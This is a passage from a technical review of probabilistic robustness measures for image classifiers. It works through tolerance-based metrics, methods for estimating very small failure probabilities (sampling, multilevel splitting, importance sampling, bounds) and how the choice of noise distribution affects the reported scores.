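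On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel grayscale images of clothing, the formula instead overestimates the error rate. It predicts errors on about 99% of images at ten times the attack size, while Sutton and colleagues measured 57.43%. On ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 color values, they found errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of images for two standard networks. This is at least consistent with the formula's prediction that failures become rarer as the dimension grows. The flat-boundary assumption explains why random sampling is a poor way to find adversarial examples, but it should not be used to calculate p for an actual network.

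The calculation also takes the distance to the boundary as given. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that, under certain assumptions about the data, most correctly classified points in a high-dimensional space lie close to the region where the classifier errs, even if that region is small. The mean of p can then be close to zero while nearly every input has an adversarial example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that this geometry alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice, because real images may occupy a structured subset of the space.

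### Two Gaussian classes

Robey and colleagues apply the spherical cap to a case in which we can write down the best classifier. The inputs of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means +c and −c and variance 1 in every direction. A share π of the inputs belongs to the positive class, the perturbations are uniform in an ℓ2 ball, and ε is smaller than the length of c. Their Proposition 4.1 gives the linear classifier with the lowest probabilistically robust error, for ρ between 0 and ½:

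$$h_\rho(x)=\text{sign}\Big(x^{\top}c\,\Big(1-\frac{v_\rho}{\|c\|}\Big)-\frac b2\Big),\qquad b=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

This is the best classifier for clean data, except that it treats each class mean as if it had moved a distance v_ρ toward the other. That distance is 0 at ρ = ½, which gives the best clean classifier, and ε at ρ = 0, which gives the best adversarially robust one.

The proposition also compares the lowest achievable robust error with the lowest achievable clean error. As the dimension d grows, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above 0, but not for ρ = 0. Robey and colleagues call this a phase transition at ρ = 0, and they prove a matching result for linear regression.

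The jump appears only when the dimension goes to infinity while ρ stays fixed. In any given dimension, v_ρ rises continuously to ε as ρ falls to 0. For example, take equally common classes, a mean of length 2, ε = 1 and d = 3,072. The robust error is then Φ(−(2 − v_ρ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z:

| Tolerance ρ | v_ρ | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
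| 0.5 | 0 | 2.28% |
| 0.01 | 0.042 | 2.51% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.108 | 2.9% |
| 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 15.87% |

### Cheap robustness or a blind spot?

Robey and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy vanishes in high dimensions if the classifier is allowed to fail on an arbitrarily small share of perturbations. This fits their criticism that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the result.

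The same mathematics can also be read as evidence that the measure stops detecting adversarial examples. For a fixed ρ, the distance v_ρ that the test checks shrinks to zero relative to ε, so passing the test becomes as easy as classifying clean inputs. Sutton and colleagues call a classifier "probabilistically stable" when its test results look excellent but an attacker can still succeed, and they describe this as a "dangerous situation" where performance is critical.

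The example with equally common classes supports the second reading. In that example, b is zero, so h_ρ is the same classifier for every ρ. All five errors in the table are for this one classifier. Its clean error is 2.28%, and requiring full adversarial robustness would not raise it. The proposition compares a robust error with a clean error, not the clean errors of two classifiers.

If 90% of inputs belong to one class, there is a trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy. The best adversarially robust classifier has an adversarial error of 7.0%, compared with 8.7% for the best clean classifier, but its clean error is 1.9% rather than 1.2%. At ρ = 0.01, the best classifier is almost identical to the clean one, so it avoids the loss of clean accuracy but misses nearly all of the gain in adversarial accuracy.

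The classifier withstands 99% of random perturbations of length ε, so a boundary at 0.042ε is far enough away for a system that faces only random noise. But robustness at a small ρ does not approximate robustness at ρ = 0. Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained for probabilistic robustness, met a tolerance of 0.01 on 88.55% of test images but classified only 0.71% correctly under a PGD attack.

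### Maximum and essential supremum

The essential supremum differs from the maximum only in ignoring errors with probability zero. Rice and colleagues therefore limit their claim that the q-norm reaches the worst case to smooth losses and explicitly exclude the 0-1 loss.

The difference hardly matters for an actual network, whose clear errors always fill some volume. It disappears if the tester samples from the finite set of images that a file can store. With a radius of 8/255, each color channel of a pixel can take at most 17 values, so an ℓ∞ ball contains at most 17³⁰⁷² images, and under uniform sampling each has a probability of at least 10⁻³⁷⁸⁰. Even if only one image in the ball were misclassified, the q-norm of the 0-1 loss would reach one half by q ≈ 12,560.

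The distinction matters more in proofs that allow any classifier. Bungert and colleagues construct one that is correct everywhere except at one of two equally likely data points. Its essential-supremum risk is 0, but its adversarial risk is ½. Their repaired measure also gives ½ because it requires the classifier to be correct on the unperturbed input too. In general, the repaired risk lies between the other two as long as μ is supported inside the ball.

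Bungert and colleagues prove that the essential-supremum risk and the adversarial risk nonetheless have the same minimum if all (Borel-measurable) classifiers are allowed and μ covers the whole ball, as uniform noise does. This is because changing a classifier on a set of probability zero can remove the errors that count only toward the maximum.

### Does a shrinking tolerance lead to the same classifier?

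Under the same conditions, Bungert and colleagues also prove that the minimum CVaR risk approaches the minimum adversarial risk as ρ goes to 0. This result covers only the minimum value, so the classifiers that achieve the minimum CVaR risk may still perform poorly in the worst case.

The counterexample has three data points on a line. The first two have label 0 and probabilities 2/5 and 1/5, and the third has label 1 and probability 2/5. The second point lies within ε of the first, and its neighborhood overlaps the third point's neighborhood. The neighborhoods of the first and third do not overlap.

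One classifier outputs 1 throughout the neighborhood of the third point and at the second point itself, and 0 everywhere else. It misclassifies the second point, which adds 1/5 to its risk. Around the first point, it is wrong only at the exact position of the second, which has probability zero under uniform noise. Its essential-supremum risk is therefore 1/5, the lowest possible. But an attacker can move the first point exactly onto the second, so its adversarial risk is 3/5, while a better classifier achieves 1/5.

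Bungert and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the sampling distribution so that it gives positive probability to real data points near x, for instance by mixing uniform noise with nearby data. Under this condition, any limit of the best classifiers is also optimal against an attacker, up to changes on a set of probability zero. The condition should rarely matter for photographs, because two photographs are almost never that close.

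The original and repaired measures differ at the other end. With the 0-1 loss, the original CVaR risk at ρ = 1 is the average failure probability. As ρ grows beyond 1 in the formula min(1, p/ρ), the risk falls toward zero for every classifier, so it never becomes the clean error. The repaired version does, because it always counts each misclassified input as a full error. Bungert and colleagues therefore say that the original fails to interpolate between clean and adversarial risk. The original still connects noise accuracy with adversarial accuracy.

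Bungert and colleagues use the term "pathological points" for misclassified inputs that the original measure counts as robust. For the repaired measure, they prove that in the limit ρ → 0, the best classifier also misclassifies a set of neighbors with positive probability mass around almost every misclassified data point. This guarantee is weak because it allows 99% of the neighbors to be classified correctly, and any network with continuous scores satisfies it wherever its label is clearly wrong, regardless of training.

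Bungert and colleagues tested the repair by drawing 100 perturbations around every misclassified CIFAR-10 image. For the vast majority of these images, the model misclassified all 100 perturbed versions, but for some it classified a large share correctly. They found no strong evidence that training with the repaired measure made this second group smaller, which they attribute to the small samples used to estimate CVaR during training.

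Small samples may also explain why lowering ρ in training does not reliably bring a network closer to adversarial robustness. These are their PGD accuracies for networks trained on the original measure:

| ρ in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68% | 1.99% |
| 0.3 | 3.02% | 7.20% |
| 0.1 | 8.94% | 0.19% |
| 0.01 | 10.76% | 0.24% |

On MNIST, adversarial accuracy rises as ρ falls, as the theory suggests. On CIFAR-10, it peaks at ρ = 0.3 and then falls almost to zero as ρ decreases further. Clean accuracy also drops, from 89.97% at ρ = 0.3 to 81.73% at ρ = 0.01. Training used only 20 random perturbations per image at a time, so the sample CVaR is the highest of the 20 losses for every ρ up to 0.05, and ρ = 0.01 sets the same training target as ρ = 0.05.

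## How can very small failure probabilities be estimated?

Twenty perturbations per image are too few to distinguish a failure probability of 1% from one of 5%. This limits testing as well as training. The smaller p(x) is, the more perturbations a tester must try, on average, before seeing a failure.

### Counting failures

Plain sampling draws n perturbations from μ, counts the k that fail and estimates p as k/n. The estimate is correct on average. Its relative error, meaning its standard deviation divided by p, is

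$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{n\,p}}.$$

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the number of draws must therefore grow roughly in proportion to 1/p. Achieving a relative error of 10% takes about 9,900 draws for p = 0.01, 100 million for p = 10⁻⁶, and 10¹⁶ for p = 10⁻¹⁴, the per-image probability derived earlier from the aviation limit.

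When k is small, a confidence limit is more useful than the estimate. The exact binomial upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. If k = 0, then (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and since ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/n. With no failures in 100 draws, the limit is about 3%, and with one failure it is 4.7%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 draws without a failure.

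The same reasoning applies to the loss. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of perturbations have a higher loss than the highest among 299 draws. These limits hold for any network, as long as the draws are made independently from μ.

Computing ProbAcc(ρ) requires deciding whether each input's failure probability is at most ρ. If ρ = 0.01 and a tester makes 100 draws per input, the input passes when at most one draw fails. An input with a true failure probability of 2% then passes about 40% of the time.

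| True p | Passes with 100 draws | Passes with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 74% | 58% |
| 2% | 40% | 1% |
| 5% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Robey and colleagues use 100 draws per image for noise accuracy and PRASS uses 200, both of this order. Zhao's survey lists the estimator for the quantile and CVaR measures as simple Monte Carlo, or plain sampling. With 100 draws, model A from the earlier comparison, which fails on exactly 1% of perturbations everywhere, would have an estimated ProbAcc(0.01) of about 74% instead of the true 100%, and a larger test set would not correct this error.

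Real networks are affected less because most images have failure probabilities far from the tolerance. For the ordinary network in PRBench, only about 5% of images had a measured failure probability between 1% and 10%. To avoid wrong passes, a tester can require 299 draws without a failure, but an input with a failure probability of 0.5% would then pass only 22% of the time.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a decision procedure based on plain sampling. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an allowed error probability β. PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − β if the failure probability p is at most θ, and "no" with the same probability if p > θ + η. The simplest way to meet this guarantee is to estimate p to within η/2, for which the paper gives a sample size of 12 ln(1/β)/η². With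 θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and β = 0.01, that is 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours of GPU time for a large image network.

That formula is very conservative. By the normal approximation, about 2.4 million draws would give the same precision at p = 0.1. PROVERO reduces the number of draws by running a series of smaller tests with different margins, because a rough estimate is enough when p is far from θ.

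Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which p stays below a low threshold. This radius correlated strongly with the size of the perturbations that gradient attacks needed to succeed, as it would for a flat decision boundary.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues reach much smaller probabilities by splitting a rare event into a chain of common ones. Their margin s reaches zero at a failure. For rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, with L₀ = −∞,

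$$\mathbb{P}[s\ge 0]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{P}\big[s\ge L_k\,\big|\,s\ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample, even if the product is tiny. The adaptive version of the method chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N perturbations from μ and compute the margin of each.
2. Set the next level at the margin that the best tenth of them reach, or at zero if at least a tenth already fail.
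3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of perturbations at or above the level.
4. Discard the rest, then copy survivors at random until there are N perturbations again.
5. Move each copy by M small random steps, undoing any step that leaves the perturbation set or falls below the level. (This rule is for uniform noise.)
6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The moves in step 5 spread the copied perturbations over the region above the current level. Without these moves, the sample would soon consist of copies of a few perturbations.

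As an example, let the margin be Z − 4, where Z is a standard normal variable. This is roughly what happens when random noise meets a flat boundary four standard deviations away. The true failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so 1,000 plain draws would contain no failure 97% of the time. If every sample of 1,000 matched its distribution exactly, multilevel splitting would proceed as follows:

| Round | Level | Share at or above it | Running estimate |
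|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.72 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1.67 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.91 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −0.28 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.317 | 0.0000317 |

A real run would fluctuate around these values, with a relative error of about 20% even if the moves worked perfectly. With M = 100, splitting would evaluate the network about 400,000 times. Plain sampling needs about 800,000 evaluations for the same error, so splitting only halves the work here. For p = 10⁻¹², splitting would need about 1.1 million evaluations to reach a relative error of one third, while plain sampling would need about nine trillion.

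Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172 and of none of the others. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed eight of the 172, which suggests that the probabilities of violating those eight were below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical run took three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling.

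They also ran it on image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 classifier had about two million parameters. The estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images, and CIFAR-10 needed more moves per round for similar accuracy.

When no failure exists, the levels approach zero without reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop and return zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. Estimates this small cannot be checked independently. For the collision network, they measured bias only on properties with a probability above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Repeated runs gave almost identical results, but they would also agree if they all missed the same failure region.

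### A test with two samples

Often a tester only needs to know whether p is below some critical value. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) introduces a variant of splitting for this purpose. It discards only the worst of the N perturbations at each step and replaces it with a moved copy of another.

Each step lowers the logarithm of the remaining probability by a random amount that averages 1/N. With N = 2, the simulation takes about 138 steps on average to reach a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If p is above 10⁻³⁰, the chance that no failure appears within 167 steps and the test passes is at most 1%. At 40 network calls per step, 167 steps take about 6,700 calls. The number of calls grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p.

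Two perturbations are enough for a yes-or-no answer but not for a good estimate. At p = 10⁻³⁰, the number of steps before a failure typically varies by about 12 from run to run. Each step halves the estimate, so this variation changes the result by a factor of about 4,000.

On ImageNet, Tit and colleagues tested 100 correctly classified photographs per network with a critical value of 10⁻¹⁵. At a radius of 0.06, they needed 1,160 calls per image for ResNet50, a standard residual network, and certified 59% of the images. The test takes little computation, but passing it gives little assurance against an attack. In an ℓ∞ ball with 150,000 color values, an image would pass even if a flat decision boundary that depends equally on all of them were only 1.2% of the radius away.

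The 1% error limit also assumes that each moved copy is independent of the others, which is strictly true only after infinitely many moves. Tit and colleagues set a critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰ and compared their test with ERAN, a formal verification tool, on 225 cases involving aircraft-avoidance networks. Their test certified every case that ERAN certified, but also nine that ERAN rejected, and its decisions were the same in all ten runs.

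Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical value that was still too high, but it seems more likely that the simulated perturbations never reached the failure regions. Their explanation is hard to believe for networks with only five inputs, because a box with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ under uniform noise would have sides about 10⁻¹⁰ times the allowed range. That is finer than standard 32-bit numbers can resolve over most of that range.

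### Gradients and importance sampling

Both splitting methods use only the network's scores and move samples at random. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) adds gradients, which a network's software can compute with little computation. Zhao describes it as combining gradients with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampler Rice and colleagues used in path sampling for q-norms.

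Importance sampling draws perturbations from a distribution ν that produces failures more often than the original distribution μ. To correct for this, it weights each failure by the ratio of its density under μ to its density under ν. The estimate is correct on average if ν can produce every failure that μ can, but it may be useless in practice if ν makes some of them extremely rare.

Suppose two failure regions each have probability 10⁻⁶ under μ. If ν concentrates on one and hits the other with probability 10⁻¹², then 10,000 draws will almost certainly miss the second region and give an estimate near 10⁻⁶, half the true value. If a draw does hit the second region, it has a weight of about a million and raises the estimated probability to about 100.

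Bai and colleagues avoid this for Gaussian noise and piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations. They find the most likely failing input, exclude the half-space beyond it, and repeat the search in the remaining space until they find no more failures. They then sample from a mixture of Gaussians centered on the points they found. Each search is a mixed integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solving it can become very slow for large networks.

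Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use an adversarial attack to find the vulnerable region. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on the attack's success and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) includes a neural network among its test problems, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. In that test, the noise changes the network's weights, not its input, and a linear approximation replaces the loss to save computation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on the uneven loss around an image.

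### Replacing the network with a linear one

Han and colleagues estimate p without waiting for failures. With two classes, let g be the lead of the predicted label at x, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every input value. If the network were linear, the failure probability would be

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g(x)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_2}\right).$$

For g = 2, a gradient of length 5 and σ = 0.1, the fraction is 4 and p is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, as in the splitting example. With more classes, adding up the probabilities for each rival would count some perturbations more than once, because one perturbation can put several rivals ahead. Han and colleagues account for this overlap with a multivariate normal distribution. Its dimension is one less than the number of classes, so it is much easier to handle than the space of images.

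The first estimator uses the gradient at x. The second averages margins and gradients over a few noisy copies of x, which makes the linear approximation more accurate when the noise is larger. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a GPU, the first took two seconds and the second took six, while plain sampling with 10,000 draws took about 20 minutes. Both estimators were more accurate for small σ and for networks that respond more smoothly to their input.

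Han and colleagues measured accuracy against those 10,000 draws, so they could not test very small probabilities. At p = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 draws would contain no failures 73% of the time. Small errors in the linear approximation also matter more in the tail. If curvature raised the effective distance from 4 to 4.4 standard deviations, p would fall by a factor of almost six.

### Bounds and exact counts

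PROVEN starts from a linear lower bound on the network's lead over a rival label t. Let m be the value of this bound at x and A its vector of weights. If the noise in each input value is independent, symmetric and at most ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{label }t\text{ overtakes}]\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|A\|_2^2}\Big)\qquad\text{for } m>0.$$

A worst-case certificate requires a lead of m > ε‖A‖₁, because an attacker can push every input value in the harmful direction. A failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ requires only m ≥ 4.3 ε‖A‖₂. If A gave equal weight to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this lead would be 6.5 times smaller than the worst-case one.

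The measured gains are much lower, since the linear bound gets looser as the ball grows. For ReLU networks on MNIST with 1,024 neurons per layer and their better linear bounds, Weng and colleagues certified a radius 76.1% larger than in the worst case with two layers, but only 33.9% larger with four. (The 32.8% that they quote for large networks comes from a different activation function.)

For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius rose from 0.00189 to 0.00209, about a fifteenth of the usual 8/255. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the radius only to 0.00210, so the linear bound, not the required probability, limits the method here.

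PROVEN also has a formula for Gaussian noise, but it is only approximate because the linear bound is guaranteed only inside the ball, and Gaussian noise can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues choose the noise so that each input value stays within its limit 99.7% of the time. With 784 independent pixels, all of them stay within their limits in only about 12% of draws.

In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) count failing inputs instead of sampling them. Their tool, NPAQ, handles binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. It translates the network and the failure condition into a logical formula whose solutions are the failing inputs. A random hash function divides the solutions into small groups, a solver counts the solutions in one group, and multiplying that count by the number of groups gives an estimate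 of the total. The user sets a limit on the relative error and the acceptable probability of exceeding it.

NPAQ's running time does not depend on how rare the failures are. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas in under 24 hours each, but the networks had at most about 51,000 parameters. Baluta and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones and found that the adversarially trained networks had more failing perturbations. These were small binarized networks, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

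### Failure regions that the search never reaches

Splitting relies on a rising margin to lead its samples toward failures. If the failures lie in a narrow peak with a probability of 10⁻⁶, surrounded by perturbations on which the network is very confident, an initial sample of 1,000 would probably miss the peak. The samples would then move toward higher margins elsewhere, and once the level had risen above the margin in the confident region, small random moves could not cross that region. The method might return 10⁻²⁰, or zero, and nothing in the output would show that the estimate was wrong. A thousand plain random draws would probably miss the peak too, but they would support only the true claim that p is below 0.3%.

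| Method | Main assumption | What it needs from the network | Can it miss an isolated failure region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling and PROVERO | independent draws from μ | labels | yes, but its confidence statement still holds |
| Splitting (Webb and colleagues, Tit and colleagues) | moves can reach every failure region | scores | yes |
| Attack-guided sampling (Tit and Furon) | the attack finds the important regions | whatever the attack needs, usually gradients | yes |
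| Search for likely failures (Bai and colleagues) | Gaussian noise, piecewise linear network | weights | no, if the search is complete |
| Linear approximation (Han and colleagues) | nearly linear scores around x | gradients | yes |
| PROVEN | independent, symmetric, bounded noise | weights | no |
| NPAQ | binarized network, uniform noise | weights | no, except with the chosen error probability |

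When an attack or a verifier has found a failure that splitting missed, and the network has few inputs, a tester can estimate a lower bound on the failure probability p by sampling a small box around that failure. If half the points fail in a box with sides a thousandth of the allowed range, then p is at least 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for five inputs under uniform noise. That would be enough to rule out a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ in the nine disputed aircraft cases. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the same result would show only that p is at least about 10⁻⁹²¹⁶.

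## How much does the choice of sampling distribution change the score?

Even an exact failure probability would depend on the sampling distribution μ as much as on the network. The network determines which perturbations fail, and μ determines how likely those perturbations are. If F(x) is the set of perturbations that give a wrong label at x, then

$$p_\mu(x)=\mu\big(F(x)\big).$$

For example, suppose a classifier reads a single sensor value and fails whenever the noise δ is above 0.9ε. Uniform noise between −ε and ε gives a failure probability of 5%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε/3, redrawn whenever it falls outside that range, gives 0.2%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε, with values outside the range set to the nearest limit, gives 18.4%. The classifier and the radius are the same in all three cases, so a reported failure probability is incomplete unless it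 includes both the sampling distribution μ and the radius.

Mean PR, ProbAcc, quantiles, CVaR and q-norms change with the sampling distribution μ, but the essential supremum depends only on which sets of perturbations have probability zero under μ.

### A bound from the ratio of densities

If two sampling distributions are similar enough, a score under one limits the score under the other. Let μ have density m and ν have density n, and suppose that n(δ) ≤ K·m(δ) for every perturbation. Then

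$$p_\nu(x)=\int_{F(x)}n(\delta)\,d\delta\;\le\;K\int_{F(x)}m(\delta)\,d\delta=K\,p_\mu(x).$$

If the density of ν is at most K times that of μ everywhere, an input that meets a tolerance of ρ under μ meets a tolerance of Kρ under ν. If the same bound also holds with μ and ν swapped, the two failure probabilities differ by at most a factor of K.

This limit on reweighting defines CVaR with ρ = 1/K. The highest failure probability that any ν within the limit can reach is min(K·p, 1), which is the CVaR of the 0-1 loss. The bound therefore cannot be improved without knowing more about the network.

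The bound is useful for a single sensor value. The density of the narrower Gaussian above is at most 2.4 times the uniform density, so if the failure probability is 5% under uniform noise, it is at most 12% under the Gaussian.

For images, however, K is enormous, because the ratios for the individual color values multiply. Increasing the radius of an ℓ∞ ball by 10% in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by 1.1³⁰⁷², or about 10¹²⁷, so the uniform density on the smaller ball is higher by the same factor. A result for the larger ball limits failures in the smaller one only if the measured failure probability is below 10⁻¹²⁷. No finite K exists in the other direction, because the larger ball contains perturbations outside the smaller one.

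Real scores change far less than this. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, increasing the radius of uniform noise from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the volume of the sampled region by about 10²⁴³ but raises the failure rate only from 38% to 53%.

The reason is that a network does not respond to most of what distinguishes the two distributions. Near a flat decision boundary, only the movement toward the boundary matters, and that movement is a weighted sum of thousands of independent changes. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately normal whatever the distribution of each change, as long as no few color values dominate it. If each change has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the boundary is at Euclidean distance m, then

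$$p(x)\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right).$$

Only the spread σ of the noise appears in this formula.

This approximation works for certain boundaries but is not guaranteed to hold for others. For example, an artificial classifier could fail whenever the average absolute change per color value is above 0.525ε. For uniform noise, that average is almost exactly 0.5ε at radius ε and 0.55ε at radius 1.1ε, so enlarging the ball by 10% would raise the failure probability from less than one in a million to more than 99.99%.

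### Were the three noises equally large?

Zhang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. (A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.) They drew 100 perturbations for each correctly classified image. At radius 0.1, the ordinary network kept the correct label under 61.7% of uniform perturbations, 44.2% of Gaussian ones and 43.2% of Laplace ones. An adversarially trained network scored 96.6%, 94.5% and 94.3%.

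Zhang and colleagues keep all three noises within the same ball, which limits the largest change, but the typical size of the change can still differ between them. Differences in the score therefore do not by themselves show that the ordinary network is especially sensitive to the shape of the noise.

The scores suggest that the Gaussian and Laplace noises were larger. Suppose that the standard deviation of the Gaussian and the scale parameter of the Laplace distribution both equal the radius, and that values beyond the radius are cut back to it. The spread after clipping is then 0.718 times the radius for Gaussian noise and 0.727 times for Laplace noise, compared with 0.577 for uniform noise. Sorting the measurements by this calculated spread gives:

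| Noise | Radius | Calculated spread | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.0462 | 76.19% | 97.89% |
| Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.0575 | 61.88% | 96.68% |
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.0577 | 61.65% | 96.59% |
| Laplace | 0.08 | 0.0582 | 60.98% | 96.59% |
| Uniform | 0.12 | 0.0693 | 47.07% | 94.85% |
| Gaussian | 0.10 | 0.0718 | 44.20% | 94.50% |
| Laplace | 0.10 | 0.0727 | 43.24% | 94.34% |
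| Gaussian | 0.12 | 0.0862 | 30.60% | 91.54% |
| Laplace | 0.12 | 0.0872 | 29.79% | 91.29% |

As the spread grows, neither network's score ever rises, even when the next entry in the table uses a different type of noise. Uniform noise at radius 0.10 and Gaussian noise at radius 0.08 have nearly the same calculated spread, and the scores under the two differ by only 0.23 points for the ordinary network and 0.09 points for the other network.

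The pattern also appears in other networks. With Gaussian, uniform and Laplace sampling at spreads near 0.058, a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 scores 89.93%, 89.73% and 89.72%, respectively. A noise-trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 scores 58.29%, 58.22% and 57.51%.

The clipping rule is inferred from these scores. If values outside the ball were redrawn instead of clipped, Gaussian noise would have a spread of 0.54 times the radius, less than that of uniform noise. The Gaussian scores should then be higher than the uniform ones, but they are lower.

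The 17-point gap at radius 0.1 therefore comes mostly from differences in the size of the noise. The three noises give almost the same score once their spreads match, even though the density ratio between uniform noise and either of the others is infinite. The ratio is infinite because clipping puts about a third of the Gaussian and Laplace values exactly at the limit, where uniform noise has probability zero. At radius 0.12, all three noises also rank the five networks in the same order.

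### When pixels change together

All three types of noise change each color value independently. This strong assumption matters much more than the choice between a Gaussian and a uniform distribution.

For example, suppose a flat boundary gives all 3,072 color values equal positive weight, and adding 0.1ε to every value crosses it. Under independent uniform noise, the average change across the values has a standard deviation of about 0.01ε, so the failure probability is below 10⁻²¹. If the noise instead adds the same uniform random number between −ε and ε to every value, making the whole image brighter or darker, the failure probability is 45%.

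Both kinds of noise give each color value the same distribution. They differ only in whether the values change together, but the score drops from nearly perfect to little more than 50%. Testing with independent noise is therefore a poor way to measure robustness to vibration, uneven lighting or a drifting sensor, which affect many pixels at once.

### The lowest score over a set of distributions

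If the tester does not know μ, one cautious option is to report the lowest score across all plausible choices of μ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define such a measure in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (ICML). They argue that testers often cannot justify μ with evidence from the application, as earlier work requires, and that the usual Gaussian and uniform choices are only illustrative.

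Let 𝓜 be a set of distributions on the perturbation set Δ. The non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) of an input is

$$\text{NPPR}(x)=\inf_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\;\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

and the classifier's score is the average over inputs. NPPR keeps the ordinary average and changes μ, whereas the q-norm does the reverse.

Wang and colleagues prove that NPPR lies between adversarial accuracy and mean PR:

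$$\text{adversarial accuracy}\;\le\;\text{NPPR}\;\le\;\text{mean PR under any }\mu\in\mathcal M.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the lowest score in a set cannot exceed any particular score in it. The left-hand one holds for each input. If no perturbation in Δ fools the classifier on that input, every μ gives a score of 1. If some perturbation does, the input counts as 0 in adversarial accuracy, and a probability cannot be below 0. Averaging over inputs preserves both inequalities.

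If 𝓜 contains every distribution on Δ, including those that always produce the same perturbation, NPPR equals adversarial accuracy, because the minimizing distribution puts all its probability on one adversarial perturbation.

Excluding point masses from 𝓜 changes little. Wang and colleagues show that NPPR can be higher than adversarial accuracy if 𝓜 contains only continuous distributions and the failures have probability zero. But a real network's failures fill some volume, and a uniform distribution on a tiny box inside that volume is continuous, yet every sample from it is a failure. NPPR over all continuous distributions is therefore 1 minus the essential supremum of the 0-1 loss. To get a value strictly between 0 and 1 at an input, 𝓜 must also limit how concentrated a distribution can be. If 𝓜 contains only distributions with density at most K times that of a reference μ, NPPR at that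 input is 1 minus the CVaR of the 0-1 loss.

It also matters whether the distribution may differ between inputs. A separate distribution for each image can never give a higher minimum than one shared by all images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\mu}\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}[h(x+\delta)=y]\Big]\;\le\;\inf_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}[h(x+\delta)=y]\Big].$$

Each image's minimum score over the allowed distributions is at most its score under any shared distribution μ. The average of these minimums is therefore at most the lowest average score that a single shared μ can give. Without restrictions on μ, the shared distribution with the lowest average score becomes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools the classifier on as many images as possible.

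### The Gaussian-mixture estimator

Wang and colleagues search for a harmful distribution with gradient descent while keeping the classifier's weights fixed:

1. A feature extractor, usually the classifier's own network, turns the image into a short list of numbers.
2. Small neural networks convert these features into the weights, means and covariances of K Gaussian distributions in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions.
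3. The method picks one of the K Gaussians according to the weights and draws a sample from it.
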